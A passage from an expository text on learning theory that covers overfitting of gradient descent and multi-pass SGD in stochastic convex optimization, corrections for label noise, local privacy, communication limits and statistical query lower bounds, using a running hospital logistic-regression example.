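The middle term is essential even though γ is tiny. The gradient for one example depends only on that example and θ, so it cannot directly depend on which coordinates are bad, since the whole sample determines that. The first step stores this information in θ, which all later gradients depend on.

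Amir and colleagues prove that the excess loss of GD after T steps with step size η can be at least of order η√T + 1/(ηT), up to a constant maximum. The standard step size, η = 1/√T, makes the first term equal to 1. To bring both terms below ε, GD needs at least about 1/ε⁴ steps, whereas SGD needs about 1/ε².

A common way to reduce overfitting is to add a penalty such as λ‖θ‖²/2 to the training loss. The exact minimiser of the penalised loss does well on new data, but in a similar construction GD still takes about 1/ε⁴ steps to get close enough to it. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (2021) extends the result to every method that uses only full-batch gradients. Any such method needs on the order of n² steps in the worst case to match the error that SGD achieves with n examples.

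### A wrong gradient at the second step

Livni noticed that in this construction the trouble starts almost immediately. A simpler loss shows why:

ℓ(θ, z) = ½√(Σ z(j)·max{0, θⱼ}²) + γ v_z·θ.

As before, the first step makes the bad coordinates slightly positive and the others slightly negative. At the new point, the square root is zero for every training example, so the empirical gradient is almost zero. A new example usually has z(j) = 1 in some bad coordinates, in which case the square root has a gradient of length 1, which the factor ½ reduces to 0.5. The population gradient is the average over new examples, and its length is between about 0.25 and 0.35, depending on the number of bad coordinates.

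For parameters chosen independently of the data, an average over 10,000 examples has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. In this example, one gradient step on the same data makes the error at least 25 times as large. A smaller step size does not help, because the gradient of a square root of a sum of squares has the same length at any distance from zero. The example needs the number of coordinates, d, to be at least about 2ⁿ, because otherwise a bad coordinate is unlikely to exist.

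### Many small steps

Small steps don't correct the gradients, but they do help the final output generalise. The explanation uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much an algorithm's output changes when one training example is replaced. If replacing one example never changes the output's loss on any example by more than s, then the expected gap between training loss and population loss is at most s. This follows from the same swapping argument that showed why private answers generalise.

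Now run GD on two samples that differ in one example, and let δₜ be the distance between the two sets of parameters at step t. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, show that

δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + 4L²η² + (4Lη/n)δₜ.

The last term comes from the example that differs, which changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. The middle term appears even if both runs use the same loss function, because two gradients of length L can differ by 2L. Convexity ensures that this difference never points in a direction that drives the two runs further apart. It can be at right angles to the line between them, however, and then the squared distance grows by up to 4L²η² at each step. Solving the recurrence gives

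δ_T ≤ 2Lη√T + 4LηT/n.

Multiplying by L bounds the gap between training and population loss. Adding the error of GD on the training loss itself, which is of order η + 1/(ηT), gives an excess loss of order

η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n.

With n = 10,000 and the standard choice of T = n and η = 1/√n = 0.01, the first term is 1, so the bound is useless. The best choice is T = n² = 10⁸ and η = n^(−3/2) = 10⁻⁶, which makes all three terms equal to 0.01. With the constants from the derivation, the bound is about 0.065. Each step averages over 10,000 examples, so GD computes 10¹² individual gradients in total.

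Bassily and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on stability, so a better analysis of the distance δ_T cannot remove the term η√T. Their example uses the maximum of all coordinates, which Amir and colleagues later adopted for their overfitting construction. One training example moves GD slightly away from the starting point, and every later step is nearly at right angles to the current parameters.

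Reusing the sample does much less harm when the loss is smooth. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) that a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never increases the distance between two runs, as long as the step size is not too large. If the runs' samples differ in one example, only that example can push them apart, and the generalization gap is at most 2L²ηT/n. The hospital's logistic regression is smooth because, if every record has length at most 1, moving θ by a distance r changes the gradient by at most r/4. GD can therefore take 100 steps of size 1. For n = 10,000, the gap is then at most 0.02 and the remaining training error at most 0.005, so overfitting is not a serious danger. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max{0, 1 − y(θ·x)}, has a corner, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

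### One pass and two passes of SGD

SGD avoids the problem as long as it uses a new example at every step, which keeps its gradients correct on average. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, one for each of 10,000 examples, its expected excess loss is at most 0.01.

This argument holds only for the first pass through the data, and practitioners usually make several. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that with the step size that is best for one pass, the excess loss can rise from order 1/√n to a constant by the end of the second pass. In the paper's construction, SGD stays close to its starting point during the first pass, while small changes in θ record the examples. From the second pass on, the gradients move θ in a direction that raises the loss on half of all new examples but on none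 of the training examples.

From the second pass on, the worst-case excess loss is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), where η is the step size and T is the total number of steps. For two passes over 10,000 examples, the best step size brings this to about 0.17, ignoring constants. To return to about 0.01, SGD needs around 10,000 passes with a step size of 10⁻⁶. Random sampling alone doesn't prevent this increase in worst-case loss. When SGD draws from n examples at random with replacement, the same result holds after about n log n steps, by which time it has probably used every example at least once. Blanc's guarantee for random subsamples is consistent with this because it requires heavily rounded gradients.

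The table shows the worst-case results for n = 10,000, without constants.

| Method | Step size | Steps | Individual gradients computed | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one pass | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| SGD, two passes | 0.01 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Constant |
| SGD, 10,000 passes | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 0.01 |
| GD, standard settings | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | Constant |
| GD, small steps | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 0.01 |
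| GD, smooth loss | 1 | 100 | 10⁶ | 0.01 |

A "constant" excess loss does not shrink as n grows, but it may still be small. In the part of the proof by Vansover-Hager and colleagues that covers 34 or more passes, the constant is only about 0.00004. They did not try to maximise it, but at n = 10,000 the guaranteed harm is far below the excess loss of 0.01 that one-pass SGD may already have. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for a second pass, but it does not imply that the hospital would notice any damage. For some non-convex problems, using the same batch twice even helps.

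Stability alone cannot explain this pattern. With a step size of 1/√n, the stability bound is already useless at the end of the first pass, when SGD performs as well as any method can. Training loss can also be much higher than population loss after one pass, which is the opposite of overfitting. Vansover-Hager and colleagues give an example in which one-pass SGD ends with an excess training loss of constant size while its population loss is close to the minimum.

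### Whether accurate gradients are necessary

Livni's question about how many examples accurate gradients require is also relevant to why gradient methods generalise. Optimisation needs about 1/ε² examples. If supplying about 1/ε² gradients that are all accurate to within ε takes more examples than that, then any learner that succeeds with 1/ε² examples must have received some gradients that were off by more than ε.

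Livni's proof for arbitrary learners uses a loss with one coordinate for each possible query q:

ℓ(θ, x) = Σ_q (q(x) + 1)θ_q²/4.

The derivative of the loss with respect to θ_q is (q(x) + 1)θ_q/2. To find the averages of k queries, a learner sets their coordinates to 1/√k and all others to zero, then calculates the averages from a single gradient. If the gradient is accurate to within ε, the root-mean-square error of these averages is at most 2ε. One gradient can therefore provide slightly more than 1/ε² useful answers. Livni combines this with known attacks on reused samples and shows that T such rounds require at least on the order of √T/ε² examples, which is 1/ε³ when T = 1/ε².

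GD cannot jump to the most revealing point, so Livni builds the attack into the loss function, a maximum of many linear pieces. The piece that determines the gradient at one step contains a query. The answer affects where GD moves next, and therefore which piece and query determine a later gradient. The loss works like a decision tree, with GD taking two steps for each query. The tree can hold about 1/ε queries while keeping GD inside the unit ball. Answering k adaptive queries to within τ takes on the order of √k/τ² examples under one of the assumptions below. With k = 1/ε and τ = ε, this gives 1/ε^2.5, up to logarithms.

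For ε = 0.01, if we ignore constants, optimisation takes 10,000 examples. Getting accurate gradients takes at least 100,000 for gradient descent under Livni's assumptions and at least a million for an arbitrary learner. Using a new sample at every step takes 100 million.

The result for GD rests on two assumptions about the respondent that supplies the gradients:

- **First-order access.** The respondent may use only the losses and gradients of the training examples at points that GD has already visited. This matters because the whole decision tree is part of the loss function. A respondent that could inspect the function elsewhere would know all possible queries in advance, and the attack depends on keeping later queries unpredictable.
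- **Post-hoc generalisation.** At every point that GD visits, the plain sample gradient must itself be within ε of the population gradient. It is not enough for the respondent to return an accurate answer by other means.

Livni calls the post-hoc generalisation assumption restrictive. The later weighted-block mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues does not satisfy it, because the mechanism can answer accurately even when the plain sample averages are wrong. With k = 1/ε and τ = ε, the mechanism needs only about 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is no more than optimisation needs. Without the assumption, Livni's decision tree therefore cannot establish that GD needs more examples for accurate gradients than for optimisation. The 1/ε³ bound for arbitrary learners does not require the assumption.

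One-pass SGD and GD with small steps both reach the best possible rate with gradients that can be far from the population gradient. Even without the lower bound for GD, this is good evidence that accurate gradients don't explain why gradient methods generalise. SGD relies on its errors averaging out, and GD relies on no single example having much influence on the final parameters.

Gradient descent can reuse a sample and keep its gradients accurate, but the guarantees are weak. Zhou, Chen and Banerjee, in *Stable Gradient Descent*, split the sample into training and validation halves and compare the two gradients coordinate by coordinate. Where they agree to within a noisy threshold, the algorithm uses the validation value. Otherwise, it uses the training value with added noise. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which limits how many steps it may take. For strongly convex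 Lipschitz losses, the error bound contains a term of order d(ln n + ln d)³/√n. With only 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, this term is about 150, too large to constrain a loss between 0 and 1. In experiments with logistic regression, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found the method competitive with GD and SGD.

In 2019, Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt proposed replacing the malicious learner assumed in the general theory with milder ones, which they called natural analysts. They model the learner as a system whose internal state changes with each answer, and limit how it can use old information. In one version the influence of old answers fades over time, and in another the earliest answers count most. The required sample size is then between those for fixed and fully adaptive queries. Gradient descent fits the fading version when each step brings different starting points closer together,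 as it does on smooth and strongly convex losses.

Livni's construction shows the limits of this approach. GD follows a simple rule that isn't designed to be adversarial, but with a suitable loss and data distribution it makes the same sequence of queries as an adversarial learner would. It may therefore be necessary to restrict the loss or the distribution as well as the learner.

### How many parameters overfitting takes

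The construction of Amir and colleagues needs more than 2ⁿ parameters, which is unrealistically many for any practical n. A standard argument shows that GD does not overfit much when d is small. With about d/ε² examples, the training loss is close to the population loss at every θ at once, so GD cannot find a point where they differ much. The remaining question is how large d must be before GD can overfit.

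Feldman had answered a related question in 2016 by showing that the training loss can have a bad minimiser when d is only proportional to n. The improvement comes from using directions instead of coordinates, because a d-dimensional space has only d coordinates but exponentially many clearly separated directions. In a simple version of Feldman's function, each example contains a random half of these directions, and its loss rises when θ points along one of them. A given direction is missing from all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With more than 2ⁿ directions, at least one is probably missing from the whole sample, and pointing θ along it raises the loss on half of all new examples.

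GD need not find the bad direction, since in Feldman's example it starts at θ = 0, which also minimises the training loss. In *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024), Schliserman, Sherman and Koren constructed a problem with d of order n² in which GD with standard settings does reach a bad minimiser. Livni reduced the required dimension to order n in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024). The worst-case error of GD is therefore of order d/n + 1/√n, the same as for the worst minimiser of the training loss. For 10,000 examples, this is about 0.02 with 100 parameters, but with 10,000 or more parameters there is no useful guarantee for standard settings.

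Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, went further and constructed a problem with d = 6n in which, with probability at least one half, the training loss has a single minimiser, which is bad. They divide the parameters into two groups. A linear term in the loss makes the first group record which examples are in the sample. Another convex term links the two groups, so that the loss is lowest when the second group points in the bad direction for the recorded sample. Every θ whose training loss is within a margin of order n^(−3/2) of the minimum is also bad. For n = 10,000, this margin is about 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. But every convex Lipschitz problem has a good θ within about 1/√n, or 0.01, of the minimum training loss. For margins between these two, it is an open question whether every θ within the margin can be bad.

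The result also partly answers how much harm can come from not stopping GD early. In the bound of Bassily and colleagues, the term ηT/n grows with the length of training, but until 2026 the only examples of matching harm required exponentially long training. Burla and Livni prove that once ηT exceeds √n, the excess loss of GD can be at least of order √(ηT/n^1.5), up to a constant maximum. With n = 10,000 and ηT = 100, as in the small-step settings above, both expressions equal 0.01. At ηT = 10,000, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1. At ηT = 1,000,000, GD can fail completely however small its steps are. The lower bound does not cover smooth losses such as the hospital's logistic regression, and how much harm training too long can do in those cases remains an open question.

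## Answering the queries from mislabelled, private or distributed data

The previous sections assumed that every label is correct and that one mechanism holds the whole sample. In practice, some labels are wrong, some people will not share their records, and some data are spread across many machines with slow connections. An algorithm that uses only averages can stay the same in all three cases, but it usually needs a larger sample.

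### Correcting for flipped labels

Suppose each label y, which is 0 or 1, flips independently with probability ν below one half. Any query φ(x, y) has a part that ignores the label and a part that depends on it:

a(x) = (φ(x, 1) + φ(x, 0))/2
b(x) = (φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0))/2
φ(x, y) = a(x) + (2y − 1)b(x).

The factor 2y − 1 is 1 or −1, and a flip reverses its sign. On average, the flips therefore multiply it by (1 − ν) − ν = 1 − 2ν. Let A be the average of a(x), B the average of (2y − 1)b(x) with correct labels, and M the average of φ on the mislabelled data. Then

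M = A + (1 − 2ν)B,

and the average that the learner wants is

A + B = A + (M − A)/(1 − 2ν).

The learner can estimate both A and M from mislabelled data, because A does not involve the labels. Kearns derived an equivalent formula for yes-or-no queries by splitting the inputs into those where the label changes the query's value and those where it does not.

For example, let x₁ be 1 for half of all patients, and let 80 per cent of those patients return. The query φ = x₁y has a true average of 0.4. If ν = 0.2, the recorded frequency is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Here a(x) = x₁/2, so A = 0.25, and the correction gives 0.25 + (0.34 − 0.25)/0.6 = 0.4.

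### The cost of the correction

Dividing by 1 − 2ν also magnifies the sampling error. The corrected function a(x) + (2y − 1)b(x)/(1 − 2ν) can take values up to 1/(1 − 2ν) in size, so Hoeffding's inequality now requires

n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/(τ²(1 − 2ν)²).

With τ = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, a query needs about 740 examples if the labels are clean and 2,050 at ν = 0.2. It needs about 18,400 at ν = 0.4, where the factor is 25, and 1.8 million at ν = 0.49. The sample size in Kearns's theorem for a whole algorithm has the same factor and, as with clean data, also depends on the logarithm of the number of possible queries or on their VC dimension.

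The formula requires ν, which the hospital may not know. In the example above, a guess of 0.3 would give 0.475 instead of 0.4. Kearns assumes only an upper bound on ν and tries closely spaced values. Near ν = 0.4, an error of 0.001 in the guess changes the factor 1/(1 − 2ν) by about 0.05, so a tolerance of roughly that size requires about 500 guesses between 0 and 0.5. The estimates of A and M do not depend on the guess, so all the runs can share one sample.

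The learner then has about 500 candidate rules and must choose one without seeing a correct label. A rule with true error e disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate

ν + (1 − 2ν)e.

At ν = 0.2, rules with true errors of 0.05 and 0.25 disagree with 23 and 35 per cent of the recorded labels. The noise narrows the difference but preserves the ranking, so the learner picks the rule that agrees best with the recorded labels. This final choice adds a term of order 1/ε², times a logarithm, to Kearns's sample size.

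Kearns used the theorem to obtain noise-tolerant algorithms for several classes that had none. One is the class of boxes, such as "age between 60 and 80 and blood pressure between 140 and 180". The standard algorithm takes the smallest box that contains every positive example, and one wrong label can stretch it across the whole space. The query version divides each axis into intervals, estimates the share of positive labels in each, and starts the box on that axis at the first interval where this share is clearly above zero.

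### Correcting a gradient

The logistic gradient (g(θ·x) − y)xⱼ is linear in y, so the learner only has to replace each recorded label y with (y − ν)/(1 − 2ν). At ν = 0.2, a recorded return becomes 4/3 and a recorded non-return becomes −1/3. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients over 60 return. Their recorded return rate is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and uncorrected gradient descent would push the prediction for this group towards that value. The corrected labels average (0.44 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.4.

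The correction extends to any decomposable loss with yes-or-no labels. For an example with recorded label y, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ν)ℓ(θ; x, y) − νℓ(θ; x, 1 − y)]/(1 − 2ν).

Averaged over the label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label at every θ, so its gradient is also correct on average. The norm of the per-example gradient can be as large as L/(1 − 2ν). At ν = 0.4, this raises the estimation complexity for a convex Lipschitz loss with L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1 from 100 to 2,500, ignoring constants.

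The minus sign in the formula can make the corrected loss non-convex. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) covers a family of models, including logistic regression, in which the label only multiplies the linear term θ·x, so changing the label cannot affect convexity. The hinge loss lacks this property. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) corrects two losses for noise among several ordered classes, and neither stays convex.

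This non-convexity does not harm gradient descent through queries, because the expected corrected loss equals the expected loss on clean labels, and the convergence proof needs only the expected loss to be convex. The problem arises when a program minimises the corrected loss on a finite sample, where the label flips do not average out exactly.

Leaving out the correction can do much more harm than a shift from 0.40 to 0.44. Long and Servedio studied linear classifiers trained with standard convex losses such as the logistic loss. They proved that for some data that a linear rule separates perfectly, random label flips at any non-zero rate can make the trained classifier no better than guessing (recalled in van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*).

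Van Rooyen and colleagues avoid this with the "unhinged" loss 1 − y(θ·x), where the labels are 1 and −1. Its gradient, −yx, is proportional to the label, so the flips multiply the expected gradient by 1 − 2ν without changing its direction. The learner does not need to know ν, but it must limit the size of θ because the loss has no lower bound. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) adds that linear loss is essentially the only convex loss that is robust to label flips in this way.

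### Noise that depends on the patient

The correction assumes that a label's chance of flipping does not depend on the input x, though it may vary over time. Kearns allows any sequence of noise rates that is fixed in advance and averages below one half, which covers a faulty system that mislabels a long run of consecutive patients. The learner shuffles the examples before using them.

If the noise depends on the input, the formula gives wrong answers. Suppose the labels in the first example flip with probability 0.4 when x₁ = 1 and never otherwise, so the overall rate is still 0.2. The recorded frequency of x₁y = 1 is now 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28, and as the sample grows, the corrected estimate approaches 0.30 instead of the true 0.40.

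An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage. Suppose the adversary flips a fifth of all labels, choosing only returning patients with x₁ = 1. This reduces the frequency from 0.4 to 0.2. The records then look exactly like clean data from a population in which 40 per cent of patients with x₁ = 1 return, so no method could recover the true frequency from them. Query algorithms do tolerate a little of this corruption, because changing a share ν of the examples moves the average of a query by at most 2ν. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore allows for almost 2.5 per cent of corrupted examples if the sampling error is small.

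### Private answers without a trusted party

The private mechanisms described earlier hold everyone's raw records and add noise to the averages. Under local differential privacy, each person applies a differentially private algorithm to their own record and sends only the result, so they don't need to trust such a mechanism with their raw data.

The classic method is randomised response, which Warner proposed for surveys with sensitive questions. Each respondent gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3. Any reply is at most twice as likely under one true answer as under the other, so the privacy parameter α is ln 2, or about 0.69. The surveyor can apply the correction for flipped labels with ν = 1/3. If 12 per cent of people would truthfully answer yes, about 37.3 per cent of the replies are yes, and the corrected estimate is (0.373 − 0.333)/0.333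 = 0.12.

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, use the same idea to answer statistical queries. Each person computes φ(z) on their whole record and adds random noise before sending it, which protects the input as well as the label. Each query goes to a new group of people, and k queries take on the order of

k log(k/δ)/(α²τ²)

people in total. New groups are worthwhile because α limits everything that one person sends. If everyone answered all k queries, each reply could use only α/k of this allowance, and the number of people would grow with k² instead of k.

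Local privacy needs many more people than a trusted mechanism. For one query to 10,000 people with α = 0.1, the trusted mechanism adds noise of about 0.003 to the average, while randomised response gives an error of about 0.2. The number of people needed also grows with the dimension d. Feldman and colleagues report that locally private versions of gradient methods by Duchi and colleagues use about d/α² times as many examples as the ordinary versions. A problem that one-pass SGD solves with 100 examples would then need about a million people for d = 10,000 and α = 1.

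### Why local privacy and query learning are equivalent

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also proved the converse, that a query algorithm can imitate any locally private learner. It has to generate messages with the right probabilities without contacting anyone:

1. The probability that a random person sends the message w is the average, over the population, of the probability that a person with record z sends w. This is the average of a function of one example, so a statistical query can estimate it.
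2. The query algorithm draws a message w from the distribution that belongs to some arbitrary fixed record.
3. It keeps w with a probability proportional to the ratio between the estimated population probability of w and its probability under the fixed record. Otherwise it draws again.
4. By privacy, this ratio is at most e^α, so the algorithm has to draw only about e^α times per message.

A class is therefore learnable with local privacy from polynomially many people exactly when it is learnable from polynomially many queries with polynomial tolerance. The conversion from locally private algorithms to query algorithms is mainly useful for impossibility proofs. Simulating a million messages with α = 1 and a total error of 0.05 requires queries with a tolerance of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that the conversion will produce useful algorithms.

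Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give an efficient private algorithm for learning parities when a trusted party holds the data. But no efficient locally private algorithm can learn parities, because no efficient statistical query algorithm can.

The equivalence also preserves the number of rounds, so learners that contact people only once correspond to query algorithms that fix all their queries in advance. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show how much adaptivity matters with a class called masked parity. In half of the examples, the label shows whether one particular bit belongs to a hidden subset. In the other half, it is the parity of the bits in that subset, possibly reversed throughout. An adaptive learner finds the subset with d queries, then uses one more to check for the reversal. A non-adaptive learner has to write that last query before it knows the subset, so it needs exponentially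 many queries to get its error reliably below a quarter. Gradient descent is also adaptive, so a locally private version has to contact a new group of people at every step.

### One bit from each example

When the data are spread over many machines, communication may be the bottleneck. Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager (2016), in *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries*, study a setting in which each party holds one example and can broadcast only b bits about it. To answer a query, a party with the value φ(z) sends 1 with probability (1 + φ(z))/2 and −1 otherwise. For instance, a party whose rescaled gradient coordinate is 0.5 sends 1 with probability 0.75. The message has expectation φ(z) and lies in [−1, 1], so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample size as before, with each party sending only one bit.

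In the other direction, 2bm queries with a tolerance of δ/(2^(b+1)m) can simulate any protocol in which m parties send up to b bits each. To generate a party's next bit, the query algorithm needs the probability of that bit given the bits that party has already sent, which is a ratio of two averages. Each additional bit shrinks the denominator and doubles the expected error. The tolerance therefore stays polynomial if b grows only logarithmically with the dimension.

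This result extends a reduction from *Learnability with Restricted Focus of Attention Guarantees Noise-Tolerance* (Ben-David and Dichterman, 1994). The paper showed that learners limited in how much data they may retrieve from each example are equivalent to query algorithms. By Kearns's theorem, any efficient learner of this kind must then have an efficient noise-tolerant version.

Steinhardt and colleagues' bound implies that learning a parity over d = 1,000 input bits requires more than 7 × 10²³ parties if each can send only 250 bits. If each party could send its whole example, slightly more than 1,000 would be enough.

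### Learning with little memory

Gradient descent needs little memory, since it can read examples one at a time and store only θ and a running sum of gradients. Other query algorithms may need all their earlier answers to choose the next query. Steinhardt and colleagues show that, in principle, little memory is enough even then. If a class has N possible targets and k queries with tolerance 1/k suffice to learn it, some learner needs only about log N · log k bits of memory and a polynomial number of examples. Writing down the target already takes log N bits. The proof shows that such a learner exists, but not how to run it efficiently.

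One application is linear regression in which only s of d weights are non-zero. The memory it needs grows with s, apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of examples grows linearly with d.

Gaussian elimination learns a parity from about d examples but stores about d² bits. Steinhardt and colleagues conjectured that any learner with much less memory needs exponentially many examples, and Ran Raz proved this for learners with fewer than d²/25 bits, which is 40,000 bits when d = 1,000.

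Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that easy problems generally remain solvable under limits on memory, communication or data quality, while the solutions to hard problems fail. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (2022) finds support for this hypothesis in the query model's success at explaining known gaps between what data allow and what efficient algorithms achieve.

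### When a direct algorithm is faster

Converting a query algorithm is a reliable way to get a noise-tolerant learner, but the result may be slower than necessary. Jackson (2001), in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, proved this for parities over d uniformly random bits. Algorithms that replace each query with a separately computed sample average need time of order 2ᵈ even if all the labels are correct, whereas a direct algorithm takes about 2^(d/2) and tolerates wrong labels. For d = 40, these figures are about a trillion and a million, ignoring other factors.

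The lower bound follows from how many parities each query can rule out. In the worst case, an answer with tolerance τ rules out at most about 1/τ² parities out of the 2ᵈ possible. Computing the answer usually takes about 1/τ² examples, so the algorithm rules out only a constant number of parities per example, whatever the tolerance. Queries that nearly always have the same value need fewer examples, but Jackson showed that they also rule out fewer parities.

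If the parity can involve only the first c log d of the d input bits, for a large enough constant c, both approaches take polynomial time, and the direct one has the smaller exponent. Jackson's result therefore concerns speed and does not show that noise-tolerant learning is possible where query learning is not. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman had already found a class of parities that can be learned efficiently at any constant noise rate but not from queries. However, their algorithm's running time is not polynomial in 1/(1 − 2ν), and Jackson left open whether every class that can be learned from noisy data in time polynomial in that quantity also has an efficient query algorithm.

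## Proving that no query algorithm can solve a problem

Jackson's bound on running time uses the fact that one answer with tolerance τ rules out at most about 1/τ² parities. The same fact shows that no efficient query algorithm can learn parities at all. The proof has four steps, which also work for many other problems:

1. Choose a large set of possible targets that are pairwise uncorrelated, so that the labels from one target do not help to predict the labels from another.
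2. Show that any single query has nearly the same expectation for almost all of these targets.
3. Let the oracle return this common value whenever the tolerance permits it. The answer then rules out only the few targets whose expectations differ from it by more than τ.
4. Divide the number of targets by the largest number that one answer can rule out. This gives a lower bound on the number of queries.

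The learner may do any amount of computation between queries, so the result does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

### The proof for parities

Suppose a patient's record x consists of d yes-or-no entries, each an independent fair coin flip, and the label is the parity of a hidden subset S of them. The label, written χ_S(x), is 1 if the number of yes entries in S is even and −1 if it is odd. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets.

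The first step is to show that the targets are uncorrelated. The product of χ_S and χ_T is the parity of the entries that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. If S and T differ, there is at least one such entry, and the parity of fair coin flips is itself a fair coin flip, so E[χ_S χ_T] = 0.

**Step 2: a query depends on few targets.** As in the correction for flipped labels, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that depends on it:

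φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x),

where a and b take values in [−1, 1]. If the target is χ_S, the expectation is E[a] + c_S, with c_S = E[b·χ_S]. If the labels were random coin flips, it would be E[a]. The target therefore affects the query only through c_S. Bessel's inequality limits all these numbers together. Because the parities are uncorrelated and χ_S² = 1, expanding a square gives

0 ≤ E[(b − Σ c_S χ_S)²] = E[b²] − Σ c_S².

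Since E[b²] is at most 1, the squares of the c_S add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² of the c_S can exceed τ in absolute value.

**Step 3: the oracle's answer.** The oracle returns E[a]. This is a permitted answer for all the other targets, and also for random labels.

**Step 4: counting.** After k queries, the learner has ruled out at most k/τ² parities. To leave only one, it needs

k ≥ τ²(2ᵈ − 1).

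With d = 50 input bits there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ parities. At τ = 0.001 one answer rules out at most a million of them, so the learner needs about 1.1 billion queries. Gaussian elimination finds the correct parity from 60 noise-free examples with probability above 99.9 per cent. Each additional bit doubles the number of queries, while Gaussian elimination needs one more example to keep the same probability of success.

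More precise answers do not solve the problem, because a learner limited to 1,000 queries would need a tolerance below 10⁻⁶, and therefore an estimation complexity above 10¹².

Accepting a less accurate prediction does not make the problem much easier either. A rule that is right 51 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.02 with the target, and by Bessel's inequality no rule can have this correlation with more than 2,500 parities. The learner is also unlikely to succeed by luck, because if the subset is random, a million queries with τ = 0.001 have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of getting any answer other than the one for random labels.

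The count of 1/τ² parities per query is exact in some cases. For example, if the query b is the majority vote of three different parities, it has a correlation of ½ with each of them and −½ with their product, which is a fourth parity. When τ is slightly below ½, this query tests all four parities, and 1/τ² is slightly above four.

The proof needs a huge number of possible targets. If the learner knows that only s = 3 of the 50 entries matter, just 19,600 subsets are left, and it can test each one with a separate query.

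### The statistical query dimension

In 1994, Avrim Blum and five colleagues extended the argument to targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. They defined the statistical query dimension of a class, for a given distribution of inputs, as the largest N for which the class contains N functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/N³ in absolute value. Their theorem, as restated by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, is that to do even slightly better than guessing, either the number of queries or 1/τ must be at least ½N^(1/3). For 50-bit parities this is about 52,000, a much weaker bound than Bessel's inequality gives.

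Szörényi, in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*, found a short proof of a stronger bound that only requires correlations of at most 1/N. Suppose a query function h, with E[h²] at most 1, has a correlation of at least τ with each of M targets. Its correlation with their sum is then at least Mτ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at most the square root of the sum's mean square, which is at most M + M²/N. Therefore

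M²τ² ≤ M + M²/N, or M ≤ N/(Nτ² − 1).

The same limit applies to the number of targets with a correlation of −τ or below. If the oracle returns 0, each query rules out at most 2N/(Nτ² − 1) targets, so the learner needs at least (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries. For 50-bit parities with τ = 0.001, this is about 560 million queries, half the earlier figure because the limits for positive and negative correlations are added together.

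The dimension also gives an upper bound on the number of queries needed. Suppose N functions from the class form a largest possible set with pairwise correlations of at most 1/N. Any target in the class must have a correlation of at least about 1/N with one of them, since otherwise it could be added to the set. The learner can find such a function with N queries of tolerance 1/(3N). A class can therefore be learned slightly better than chance with polynomially many queries of polynomial tolerance exactly when its dimension is polynomial.

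Learning to high accuracy can be much harder than learning to lower accuracy. In Szörényi's example, the label is 1 whenever the first bit is 1, and otherwise it is a parity of the remaining bits. Always predicting 1 is right 75 per cent of the time and takes no queries, but reaching 99 per cent requires finding the parity. The 1994 dimension does not reflect this difficulty because any two different targets in the class have a correlation of ½. Szörényi and Feldman independently found versions of the dimension that cover learning to high accuracy.

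### Problems without labels

Detecting a hidden clique is not a classification problem, so Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues needed a more general dimension. The learner has to decide whether the data come from a reference distribution D₀ or from some member of a family of alternatives. For two alternatives D₁ and D₂, the correlation relative to D₀ is

E[(D₁(z)/D₀(z) − 1)(D₂(z)/D₀(z) − 1)], with z drawn from D₀.

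The general definition uses average correlations, because requiring every pair to have a small correlation would be too strict. Most possible cliques hardly overlap, but some overlap heavily. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for labelled data. In this version, the statistical dimension at threshold γ is the largest N such that every subset with at least a 1/N share of the targets has an average correlation of at most γ. The average includes each target's correlation with itself.

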